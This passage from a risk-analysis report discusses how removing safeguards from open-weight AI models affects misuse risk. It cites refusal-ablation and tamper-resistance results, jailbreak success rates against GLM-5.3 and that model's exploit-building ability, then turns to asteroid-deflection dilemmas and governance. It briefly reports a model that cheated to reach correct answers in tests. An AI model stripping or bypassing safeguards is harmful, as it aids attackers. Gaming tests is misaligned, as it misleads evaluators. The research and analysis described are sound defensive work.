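| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | No usable version | 0.65 |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap between the original model and the version without safeguards widens as models grow. That is broadly right, although only the capability of the version without safeguards increased at every step. The gap was smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, because the larger original model already complied with 18% of the requests.

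In the Qwen 2.5 family, the safety gap after refusal ablation rose from 0.10 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 32 billion. Much of that rise came from better safeguards, as the models' compliance before ablation fell from 75% to 20%. A developer could shrink its safety gap by making its safeguards worse, so a regulator should look first at a model's score with its safeguards removed.

Larger models also lose less quality when someone removes their safeguards by fine-tuning. On harmless trivia questions, the smallest Llama model's quality score fell from 80% to 58%, while the largest model's fell only from 97% to 92%. Refusal ablation barely changed the quality of any Llama model tested. Estimates that assume attackers end up with a damaged model will therefore become less reliable as models grow.

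Some of the damage did not require bad intent. Fine-tuning the largest Llama model on 50 examples, all with safe answers, raised its compliance with biological weapons requests from 3% to 60%.

These scores are useful for comparing models, but a score of 0.8 doesn't mean an attacker would succeed 80% of the time. Guessing alone gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, and a model that knows the biology may still give poor instructions. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no realistic test with expert answers, and publishing one could be dangerous.

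The safety gap also differs from uplift, because a new model can have a large gap but offer attackers nothing new if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available. Without such an alternative, nearly everything the stripped model can do may be uplift. A laboratory therefore needs to measure both. Testing only the safeguarded version, which Dombrowski and colleagues found was the usual practice, is not enough to measure either.

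### Whether safeguards can survive tampering

Developers could release model parameters with less risk if safeguards were better at surviving deliberate changes to those parameters, a property called tamper resistance. Researchers have proposed dozens of defences. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering.

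For each model and attack, the researchers searched for the most damaging version of the attack that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search can produce models that comply but are of little use. In one case, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the test fell from 59% to 18%.

Each harmful answer received a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model, including the defended ones, had at least one weakness that could be exploited to raise its score above 0.74 while preserving most of its ability.

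The researchers also applied seven published defences to three models. The table gives some of the harmfulness scores after an attack on each model, with and without the defence. The first two rows are averages across the malicious attacks.

| Defence and model | Attack strength | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRL, Llama 3 8B Instruct (developers' own version) | Full | 0.85 | 0.85 |
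| TAR, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Full | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Booster, Qwen3 8B | Weakened | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Booster, Llama 3 8B | Weakened | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| TAR variant, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Weakened | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The defences in the last three rows had been tuned against the weakened attack, and none of them brought the score below 0.82 against the full-strength version.

The better results are still useful to companies that sell fine-tuning. These companies can limit how much harmful data a customer slips in, so a customer's attack may be closer to the weakened attack than to the full one. Someone with a private copy of an open-weight model faces no such limits. CRL also reduced the average harm from fine-tuning on harmless data from 0.35 to 0.26.

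Some defences damage the model they protect. The developers' own version of TAR scored about 18% on the knowledge test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model, although part of the drop came from the model failing to follow the answer format. Few businesses would choose a model whose performance had dropped that much.

A laboratory shouldn't rely on a defence that only its inventors have tested. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which inventors often reported that their defences survived thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers confirmed several hundred at most.

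Most of the tested models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter. The tests covered defences that preserve refusals but not models that never learned the dangerous material, so the results are no reason to give up on filtering training data.

### GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing its parameters for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model is unusually good at finding flaws in software and at writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to attack systems. Several organisations have since tried to establish how much it helps attackers.

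Anthropic published its estimate on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had given only to trusted defenders because it could build exploits. GLM-5.3 built an exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

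Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with safeguards. A skilled attacker with GLM-5.3's parameters could have removed the refusals anyway, so these techniques mainly help people who lack the skill to alter a model.

Exploits may also have become cheap. Le Fil IA (2026), an AI-written news summary in French, reports Anthropic's finding that a lighter version of GLM-5.3 assembled a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40. The summary adds that versions without safeguards were already circulating.

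Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, so it matters that others reached similar conclusions. Fasano and colleagues quote a 17 September assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that ranked GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October, Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop exploits was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

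The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer, multi-stage attacks. The model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result for an open model, though behind the leading models. Counting a scenario as completed after a single success is a generous standard, since an attacker may get only one attempt before a defender notices.

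In separate tests, the model broke its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes this as cheating. Evaluators therefore have to check how a model reached its answer before treating a high score as evidence of skill.

### How much GLM-5.3 added

These results describe what GLM-5.3 can do. To estimate uplift, one also has to know what attackers could use before it.

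The open alternatives were clearly weaker. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the previous GLM model's cyber capabilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. According to CAISI, another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, then overtook GLM-5.2 with 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets through the steps from a flaw to a working exploit.

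Z.ai reported scores on the same benchmark of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, as Baptista and Chen wrote for Reuters. Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, but the increase from 32% to 54.4% is large. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws and confirm they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Finding flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, so the ExploitBench result is more worrying.

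An attacker who could jailbreak a closed model had a better alternative to GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts sceptics' observation that GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GLM-5.3 may have added little technical ability for someone who could reliably get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, though it would still have offered privacy.

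The uplift was therefore probably largest for people who could follow instructions and pay for computing but couldn't jailbreak a well-defended model. None of the published tests measured this directly. That would require giving some people GLM-5.3 and others the best earlier alternative, then comparing what each group achieved in a safe environment.

Defenders had some time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that recent open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.3 fits that estimate, since its parameters appeared between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

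Fasano and colleagues report that, in the meantime, defenders using Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also note that defenders can now use GLM-5.3 itself. But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a patch and they install it, and a shrinking lead leaves less time for both.

### The dispute over what followed

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, replied to Anthropic's warning on 6 October. According to Blanco's summary, Lambert argued that the case for banning open models was weaker because, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it.

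The absence of reported attacks after a month counts against predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about how much the model helps attackers, because they seldom reveal which model they used, and running a private copy leaves no records with the developer. A month is also a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack, and for others to discover it, investigate it and publish their findings.

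The evidence became harder to interpret later in October, when researchers and companies disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that people began calling the month "Black October". On 25 October, Lambert and Florian Brand discussed whether they had been wrong about open models and what would change their minds (Lambert, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*).

Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) linked the disclosures to the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. But his best guess was that behind-the-scenes work to patch the internet had sped up as more people joined it. He thought reports of strained emergency teams looked like "the system working".

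Both readings of a surge in disclosures are plausible, because defenders with better tools will find and report more flaws, and so will investigators cleaning up after attacks. The number of disclosures also doesn't show whether an open model, a closed model or a person found a given flaw. A better measure would be how many flaws attackers exploited before a patch was available, and whether that number rose faster than the number defenders fixed before they were exploited.

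Lambert's willingness to revisit his view within a month is a good example for anyone who makes such estimates. It would have been easier to judge who was right if both sides had said in August what they expected by the end of the year.

### Signs that an estimate was wrong

Whoever decides whether to publish a technique should record their main assumptions and the evidence that would contradict each one. The following signs would apply to the worked example and to most real cases.

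| Assumption | Sign that it was wrong |
|---|---|
| Attackers already have an alternative that is nearly as good | Criminal sellers quickly replace their older methods with the new one |
| Few unskilled people will manage to use it | Someone releases an easy tool or a hosted service |
| Removing safeguards will weaken the model | An independent tester makes a stripped version that performs as well as the original |
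| Defenders will benefit from publication | Developers' next models fail against the same method |
| Publication will lead to serious attacks | After a year, investigators who look for the technique keep finding older ones |

The easy-to-use tool is the most useful of these signs to watch for, because it can appear before any harm occurs. A laboratory can also repeat its safety gap test every few months with the latest public methods. If the score without safeguards jumps, the laboratory's original estimate was too low.

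Evidence from real attacks arrives late. The counter-terrorism researchers have recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which an AI model gave practical help, but they warn that arrests and prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. A first month without incidents should therefore change an estimate only slightly, while a full year without them should count for more if investigators were looking for them.

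## The asteroid deflection dilemma

Astronomers had to make a similar estimate in the 1990s, before anyone had built the technology to deflect asteroids. They had the advantage of knowing roughly how often asteroids hit Earth, from craters and telescope surveys, so they could quantify the danger that deflection would remove and ask whether misuse would add a larger one.

### The original argument

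Sagan and Ostro began by noting that large impacts are rare. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would ruin harvests worldwide and probably kill more than a billion people, but one hits Earth only every few hundred thousand years. They put the chance of such a disaster in the next century at one in a few thousand. Averaged over time, that is about 3,000 deaths a year, compared with about 3 million from smoking at the time.

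The most discussed deflection method was to set off nuclear explosions just above the asteroid's surface. One large blast might break the asteroid apart, so operators would "herd" it with several smaller ones and check its orbit after each. Sagan and Ostro accepted that causing an impact this way is harder than preventing one, but not by orders of magnitude.

An attacker would not have to wait long for a suitable asteroid, either. Of the roughly 100 large asteroids then known to cross Earth's orbit, about one a century would pass close enough for someone to push it into Earth. Sagan and Ostro thought there were about 2,000 in all, which implies about 20 opportunities a century once astronomers had mapped them. For one known asteroid, 1991 OA, explosions totalling about 60 megatons, slightly more than the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, would be enough to cause an impact in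 2070.

Alan Harris and Gregory Canavan joined Sagan and Ostro for a longer paper, *The Deflection Dilemma* (1994). They estimated that a system able to change an asteroid's speed by about 1 metre per second would have about 100 opportunities for misuse for each time it was needed. Such a ratio can arise from simple geometry. A system that can shift an asteroid's path by ten times Earth's radius can steer into Earth any asteroid that would cross a circle ten times as wide as the planet, which has 100 times the area. More powerful systems can reach more asteroids, and they advised against building one that could act on a few days' notice.

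Sagan and Ostro recommended searching for dangerous asteroids before building deflection systems. Six telescopes could find more than 95% of the asteroids at least 1 kilometre across within 30 years, for about $300 million. If one were on course for Earth, there would probably be decades to respond, with cheaper and safer methods than those available in 1994.

Their plan had a gap because comets from the outer solar system may be detected only a few months before impact. Sagan and Ostro thought comets might account for a quarter of the serious danger. The gap looked smaller after Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, attributed to asteroids at least 99% of the risk from objects of the sizes that matter most.

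### The arithmetic

Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* recounts Sagan's comparison of two risks. The chance of needing to deflect an asteroid in any 50-year period is about 1 in 10,000, and he thought the chance of someone misusing deflection technology was almost certainly larger. But an attempt at misuse might fail, so the comparison also needs an estimate of how much harder it is to make an asteroid hit Earth than to make it miss.

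Let n be the natural risk of an impact per century, p the chance that someone tries to steer an asteroid into Earth during that century, and k the number of times harder it is to hit Earth than to miss. Suppose that deflection always works when the world needs it, and that an attempt at misuse succeeds one time in k. Building the technology then reduces the total risk only if:

p/k < n, or p < k × n

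In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the chance of an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hitting Earth in an average century is about 1 in 6,000. For the next century it is only about 1 in 120,000, because astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids and know that none is on course to hit. The remaining risk comes from the 5% they haven't found.

The table shows how low the chance of an attempt must be for the technology to make the world safer.

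| Difficulty of hitting Earth compared with missing it | Average century | Next century |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 120,000 |
| 10 times harder | 1 in 600 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 1,000 times harder | 1 in 6 | 1 in 120 |

Suppose the chance of an attempt in the next century is 1 in 1,000. If hitting Earth is 10 times harder than missing it, the risk from misuse is 1 in 10,000, which is 12 times the natural risk. If it is 1,000 times harder, the risk from misuse falls to 1 in a million, about an eighth of the natural risk.

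The chance of an attempt determines the result because it is the least certain input. Astronomers can count asteroids, and engineers can test how accurately they can move one. But nobody has tried to use an asteroid as a weapon, so we have no record for estimating how often people would. Sagan and Ostro pointed to Hitler and Stalin as evidence that people capable of such an act can come to power. Their examples make it hard to be confident that the chance over a century is below 1 in 12,000, but they don't show that it is higher.

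Deflection can't stop an asteroid that nobody has found, so even someone who favours building the technology needs the survey first. Continuing the survey will either lower the natural risk further or find an asteroid on course to hit Earth, in which case n rises almost to 1 and building becomes the obvious choice. Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait therefore doesn't depend on knowing p, as long as the survey gives enough warning.

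Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, estimate that a smaller asteroid, still large enough to devastate a region (at least 140 metres across), hits Earth about every 30,000 years, a chance of about 1 in 300 per century. Astronomers have found only about 30% of asteroids between 140 metres and 1 kilometre across. If none of those found is on course to hit Earth, the remaining risk is about 1 in 430 per century. If steering an asteroid into Earth is 10 times harder than steering one away, building a deflection system reduces the risk as long as the chance that someone attempts an attack is below about 1 in 43. A chance below 1 in 43 is much more plausible than one below 1 in 12,000, although each disaster would also be much smaller.

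### Whether an asteroid would make a usable weapon

Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, raises objections that bear on both of the uncertain inputs.

The precision argument concerns k. An attacker has to hit one small target, while a defender can send the asteroid anywhere except Earth. According to a formula from Byers and Boley, shifting the point at which an asteroid passes Earth by one Earth radius requires changing its speed by about 3.5 centimetres per second, divided by the number of years left before it arrives.

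With ten years left before impact, a defender needs to change the asteroid's velocity by about 3.5 millimetres per second, and a larger change usually does no harm unless it breaks the asteroid apart. An attacker using an asteroid that would pass 50 Earth radii away, somewhat closer than the Moon, needs a change 50 times as large, or 17.5 centimetres per second. That change must also be accurate to within about 2%, because the asteroid will miss if its path is off by more than one Earth radius.

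A single collision with a spacecraft is unlikely to be that accurate, because debris from the crater adds to the push by an amount that depends on what the asteroid is made of. Current methods are also weak. Byers and Boley's figures for NASA's 2022 test, which crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 170 metres across, suggest a change in velocity of roughly 1 millimetre per second. A change that small takes 35 years to shift an asteroid's path by one Earth radius. Open Forum's *Planet wars* had exaggerated considerably in warning that a successful test would demonstrate "a destructive capability vastly exceeding that of nuclear weapons".

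The precision argument is weaker for a mature deflection system. An attacker with good tracking could correct the course with further pushes, much as Sagan and Ostro expected defenders to do. So k may be very large today but shrink as the technology improves.

Founders Pledge's other objections mostly concern p, the chance that anyone would try. It cites a 2002 analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that an attacker might wait a month or two for an asteroid with the force of a nuclear weapon to come within reach. The asteroid would then take months to arrive. By then the political dispute might be over, and the intended victim would probably have seen the asteroid coming and might be able to deflect it. A very large impact could also harm the attacker's own country. States with nuclear weapons already have a faster weapon, and a group that wanted to kill as many people as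 possible would find contagious biological weapons cheaper.

These are good reasons to think few states would choose such a weapon, but they don't rule it out. Founders Pledge concedes that armed forces sometimes pursue weapons of doubtful military value, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. It also accepts that the risk could grow if people settle other planets, since an attacker there wouldn't have to live with the effects on Earth's climate.

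A smaller asteroid would be easier to hide as a weapon. Astronomers know nearly all the asteroids over 1 kilometre across, but smaller ones can go undetected until they are close. In July 2019, astronomers discovered one that was between 57 and 130 metres wide a day before it passed within 65,000 kilometres of Earth. In principle, someone who found such an asteroid years earlier could keep it secret and prepare to use it. Byers and Boley think secrecy is unrealistic, because astronomers routinely share their observations and usually need those of other observatories to work out an orbit.

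If an attacker steered an asteroid toward Earth, others could push it away again only if they had the technology ready. Once one state has built it, the others have a reason to build it too, which weakens the case for waiting. Sagan and Ostro considered this kind of balance, in which states with the technology keep each other in check, and called it wildly unrealistic. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes a related worry in the United States that foreign states could misuse the technology if it were shared with them.

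### Whether cruder methods are safer

Ord suggests choosing methods that are hard to misuse. He argues that nuclear explosions are powerful enough to knock an asteroid off course but too crude to aim it at a particular country, so they may be the best method to develop. Choosing such methods raises k without relying on anyone's good intentions.

The idea is attractive, but nuclear explosions may not be a good example of it. Byers and Boley think nuclear explosions offer more control than collisions, because a spacecraft can study the asteroid first and then set off the explosive on whichever side is best. Sagan and Ostro's example of misuse, which involved the asteroid 1991 OA, relied on nuclear explosions. Someone who doesn't care which country an asteroid hits also needs less accuracy than someone with a particular enemy. And a state could use the explosives directly as weapons, without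 an asteroid.

Crude methods are also risky for defenders. An asteroid that misses Earth may enter an orbit that brings it back a few years later, and according to Scientific American, nuclear explosions can't be controlled well enough to prevent this. The magazine preferred a collision, followed if necessary by a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that flies beside an asteroid and slowly pulls it with its own gravity. An attacker would want the same fine control. The gravity tractor's weak pull offers some protection, because it takes months or years to have much effect, which would give other countries time to notice.

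### Accidents and sabotage

Arguments about motive don't apply to accidents, which Ord says could happen while people are capturing asteroids to mine them. He considers a human-caused impact extremely unlikely, but thinks it may still be a bigger risk than a natural one.

The precision argument also applies to accidents, because an asteroid that a failed mission pushes by the wrong amount while it is far away will almost certainly miss Earth, for the same reason that an attacker would struggle to hit it. The argument is much less reassuring when someone deliberately brings an asteroid close to Earth, as some mining proposals would, because a small error could then cause an impact. The accident risk therefore depends more on how people use the technology than on whether it exists.

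Sabotage can also cause an impact without precise aiming. Founders Pledge imagines a doomsday cult that hacks a mission to deflect a dangerous asteroid and switches off the spacecraft, so the asteroid hits Earth on its natural course. This can happen only when an asteroid is already headed for Earth, so it makes deflection less reliable but doesn't create a new source of impacts. Hijacking a deflection test on a harmless asteroid would create one, but the hackers would have to aim the asteroid.

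### The "real deflection dilemma"

A mission to save the people at an asteroid's predicted impact point can endanger others who were safe before, even when everyone involved wants to protect them. *From impact refugees to deterritorialized states* (Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio, 2021) discusses this as the "real deflection dilemma."

The problem arises because pushing an asteroid off course moves its predicted impact point across Earth's surface before moving it off the planet. In Morrison's example, a spacecraft gradually pushes an asteroid heading for country A, and the predicted impact point crosses countries B, C and D. If the engine fails partway, the asteroid may hit country C, which would have been safe if nobody had acted.

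Countries may therefore disagree about which way to push. *To Deflect Killer Asteroids, Humanity Must Work Together* (Wall) gives an example from Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut who campaigned for asteroid defence. If an asteroid were heading for the North Atlantic, Russia and China might want to push it west, so that a mission that fell short would spare Asia. The United States and Canada might want to push it east. The countries would also have to agree before anyone was sure the asteroid would hit, because waiting until they were sure could make it too late to move it.

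Physics may limit the choice of direction, because a spacecraft that collides with an asteroid can usually push it much more easily one way than the other. In one case that Byers and Boley describe, the impact point would have to move a little over half an Earth radius to leave the planet in one direction and more than one and a half in the other. If only the longer route is practical, the impact point has to cross more of Earth, and the mission needs a heavier spacecraft, a faster collision or several collisions.

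An exercise at a 2019 planetary defence conference showed how a deflection might only partly succeed. Participants had eight years to deal with an imaginary asteroid, 140 to 220 metres across, heading for Denver. Space agencies launched six spacecraft to collide with it, and three reached it. The main body missed Earth, but a 60-metre fragment broke off and headed for New York. Participants had considered sending a nuclear explosive as a backup but couldn't agree on it in time, so they had no way to stop the fragment.

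Several countries could also make matters worse by acting separately. Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio describe a scenario in which one state pushes an asteroid away from its own territory and a second state pushes it again, both for defence. The asteroid lands in the ocean and causes a tsunami that strikes a third state.

Waiting for better technology helps with this problem, because a more accurate push is less likely to fall short. But accuracy also makes it easier to aim an asteroid at Earth. A cruder, more forceful method is harder to aim and may move the asteroid clear of Earth in one push, but it is more likely to break the asteroid into pieces that nobody can steer.

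## How asteroid deflection is governed and what carries over

No treaty specifies which way to push a threatening asteroid or who must do it. Space agencies and astronomers have two advisory bodies, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). Everything else depends on older treaties and on what individual countries choose to build.

### Two bodies that advise

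IAWN deals with detection. In February 2025 it had 61 signatories from 28 countries, including observatories, space institutions and independent astronomers. They send their observations to a shared archive, which three centres separately use to calculate the chance of an impact. One belongs to NASA, one to the European Space Agency (ESA), and the third is a service called NEODyS. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) reports that IAWN began preparing its first official warning only once all three centres agreed that the chance had passed the set threshold.

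SMPAG, a group of space agencies with 19 members in early 2025, deals with missions. If IAWN issues a credible warning, SMPAG recommends ways to deflect the asteroid and informs the governments that would have to pay. Under its terms of reference (SMPAG, 2019), its steering committee decides nearly everything by consensus, each member funds its own work, and membership creates no obligation to cooperate.

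Neither body can order anyone to do anything. Byers, Boley and Hook (2023) point out in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree* that SMPAG isn't part of the United Nations, although the UN's space office provides its secretariat. They think this informality helps agencies from hostile countries talk to each other. It also means a single member could stop SMPAG from issuing a recommendation. The others could keep meeting under another name, but their advice would carry less weight.

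### Thresholds for action

The two bodies agreed in advance on what would justify acting. The table lists the thresholds from SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018).

| Action | Chance of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | Any |
| Countries start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
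| SMPAG starts planning possible missions | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

Each threshold has a stated reason. The 1% figure for warnings is a compromise between alarming people needlessly and telling them too late. Preparation on the ground requires a higher probability because astronomers must first work out the risk corridor, the strip of Earth's surface along which the asteroid might hit. The minimum size for that step is low because the object that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013, which was about 18 metres across, did surprising damage for its size.

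Mission planning starts on weaker evidence than evacuation planning because missions take longer to prepare. With decades of warning, a spacecraft could visit the asteroid first and perhaps leave a radio transponder on it so astronomers could track it precisely. *A Planetary Defense Demonstration Mission* (Chabot et al., 2024) describes the policy more strongly, as calling for an actual reconnaissance mission once the chance of impact passes 1%.

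### Treaties that bind

Most of the leading space powers have joined the relevant treaties and are bound by them, but lawyers still disagree about how the treaties apply to asteroids. The fullest analysis comes from a group of legal experts who gave their own views, not those of any government. SMPAG (2021) submitted their conclusions to the UN's space committee.

The Outer Space Treaty requires states to share the results of their space activities as far as practicable. The experts think this requirement covers information about a dangerous asteroid. The treaty also makes each state responsible for what its private companies do in space. But no rule of international law requires a state to defend another from an asteroid. Simó-Soler and Peña-Asensio warn that a threatened country without its own technology could face abusive demands in return for help.

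The strictest rules concern nuclear explosives. The Outer Space Treaty forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids any nuclear explosion in space, whatever its purpose. SMPAG's experts concluded that this rules out using a nuclear device against an asteroid. The Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits nuclear powers from giving such a device to another country for a joint mission.

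Byers and colleagues think a spacecraft could lawfully carry a nuclear device as a backup, even though the United States, Britain and Russia couldn't lawfully detonate it. However, Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin argue in *Enabling planetary defense* (2026) that the test ban treaty might not apply to an explosion far from Earth, because it was meant to protect the environment people live in. That reading is hard to reconcile with the treaty's text, which covers "any other nuclear explosion" as well as weapons tests.

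A state that broke the ban to prevent a catastrophe might have a defence. SMPAG's experts describe three: the state had no other reasonable way to save lives, the act was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, or the states concerned had consented. The UN Security Council could also authorise the explosion, and its decision would override other treaties. It can act quickly when its members agree, as it did the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and the General Assembly can only make recommendations.

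Liability is less settled. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state took every reasonable precaution. If a spacecraft nudges an asteroid and the asteroid then hits a different country, the spacecraft has caused the damage only indirectly. SMPAG's experts think the launching state would ordinarily still be liable, but they advise countries to settle the question before a mission.

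### National programmes

The advisory bodies own no spacecraft, so any defence depends on national programmes. NASA funds the most significant asteroid searches, according to Byers and Boley. Kendal and colleagues list the United States, Russia and South Korea among the countries with relevant capabilities, and cite reports that China has advertised for experts to join a planetary defence taskforce. None of these countries has a clear mandate to act for the rest of the world, and no nation seems willing to take on the responsibility, according to SMPAG's work plan.

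### DART, a public test on a harmless target

On 26 September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened Earth (Greenwood, 2026, *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission*).

Other space agencies knew about the DART test long before it happened. A SMPAG planning document named it as an upcoming demonstration, and agencies routinely tell each other about their missions at the group's meetings. For example, the *Summary of the 17th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* records the Japanese agency's plan to visit a 30-metre asteroid in 2031.

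Dimorphos used to take about 11 hours and 55 minutes to circle Didymos. The collision shortened that by about 33 minutes, according to *Near Earth Asteroids* by Kofler, who works for the UN's space office. Telescopes on Earth could measure the change, so nobody had to rely on NASA's account of the result.

ESA then sent its own spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the damage. In November 2026, Hera found that the collision had flattened one side of Dimorphos and left a crater across the full width of that side. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) describes this as one of the mission's surprises. Scientists had disagreed about whether the impact had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither. Hera also found hundreds of boulders flying around the two asteroids.

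Testing on a harmless asteroid therefore let engineers safely learn how much they could move it and how poorly they could predict the other effects. An asteroid with a different structure might respond differently, so one successful test is good evidence that the method can work, but much weaker evidence that it will work on one that threatens Earth.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4, from alert to all-clear

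A NASA-funded telescope in Chile first reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. On 29 January 2025, IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the chance of that impact at 1.3%. The asteroid was probably 40 to 90 metres across, and at the larger end of that range it could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The possible impact sites ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia.

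The UN's space office passed the warning to every member state, because the asteroid was the first to meet the criteria for doing so. SMPAG discussed the asteroid at its meeting on 5 and 6 February and concluded that it was too early for immediate action. The impact probability was already high enough for SMPAG to start planning missions, but the asteroid's estimated size ranged from below the 50-metre limit to above it. The group used its judgement, which it was free to do because it only advises.

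The impact probability kept rising, from the 1.9% that IAWN (2025) reported to a UN subcommittee in February to 3.1% by 18 February. Five days later it had fallen to 0.004%, about 1 in 26,000. IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) stated that the asteroid posed no significant threat to Earth for the next century.

When an asteroid is going to miss Earth, astronomers should expect the estimated chance of impact to rise and then suddenly fall. Suppose they know only that the asteroid will cross a line 980,000 kilometres long, and that every point on the line is equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so it takes up 1.3% of the line, which is the chance of impact. Better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. Once further observations shorten the line enough to exclude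 Earth, the chance drops almost to zero. Real calculations don't treat every point as equally likely, but the effect is the same. IAWN had said in its first warning that the probability might climb to a few tens of per cent before the asteroid faded from view, though it was more likely to fall below 1%.

When the asteroid became too faint for ordinary telescopes in spring 2025, it still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. A team found two brief opportunities to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, although most people had assumed that astronomers would have to wait until 2028 to learn more, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). The following month, NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact too. The asteroid should pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon.

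The warning system worked well, but this was an easy case. It needed only telescopes and announcements, and the danger disappeared before anyone had to launch or pay for anything. IAWN lists only the two notices about 2024 YR4, so the procedure has been used for just one asteroid. If the probability had stayed at 3% when the asteroid faded from view, governments would have had to choose between building a mission that was probably unnecessary and waiting until June 2028, which would have left about four and a half years to act.

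### What is missing

Kendal and colleagues think the episode showed how little governments had settled. In their words, the public saw "the activation of a plan to make a plan". They want a new agreement that would make some duties and prohibitions legally enforceable and would leave countries to negotiate other actions case by case.

They consider the original fear, that someone would steer an asteroid into an enemy, mostly discredited because it would be impractical. They worry more that deflection equipment could be put to other uses, such as attacking satellites. A rocket built to hit an asteroid resembles one built to hit a satellite, and a laser that can vaporise rock can also damage a satellite. A country that tests such equipment may alarm its rivals even if its intentions are good.

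They also argue that the liability rules discourage rescue, because a state that tries to help another country threatened by an asteroid and fails could owe an enormous sum, while a state that does nothing owes nothing. To fix this, many states could adopt a mission plan together and share the liability, although Kendal and colleagues accept that current legal practice probably wouldn't support this.

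Kendal and colleagues propose guidelines that include civilian and military oversight of dual-use technology, international control to prevent unauthorised use, and seats for countries that can't launch rockets. The regions most at risk would have a right to request and receive help. These are sensible aims, but the guidelines don't say who would belong to the agreement, and a right to help means little unless some country has a duty to provide it.

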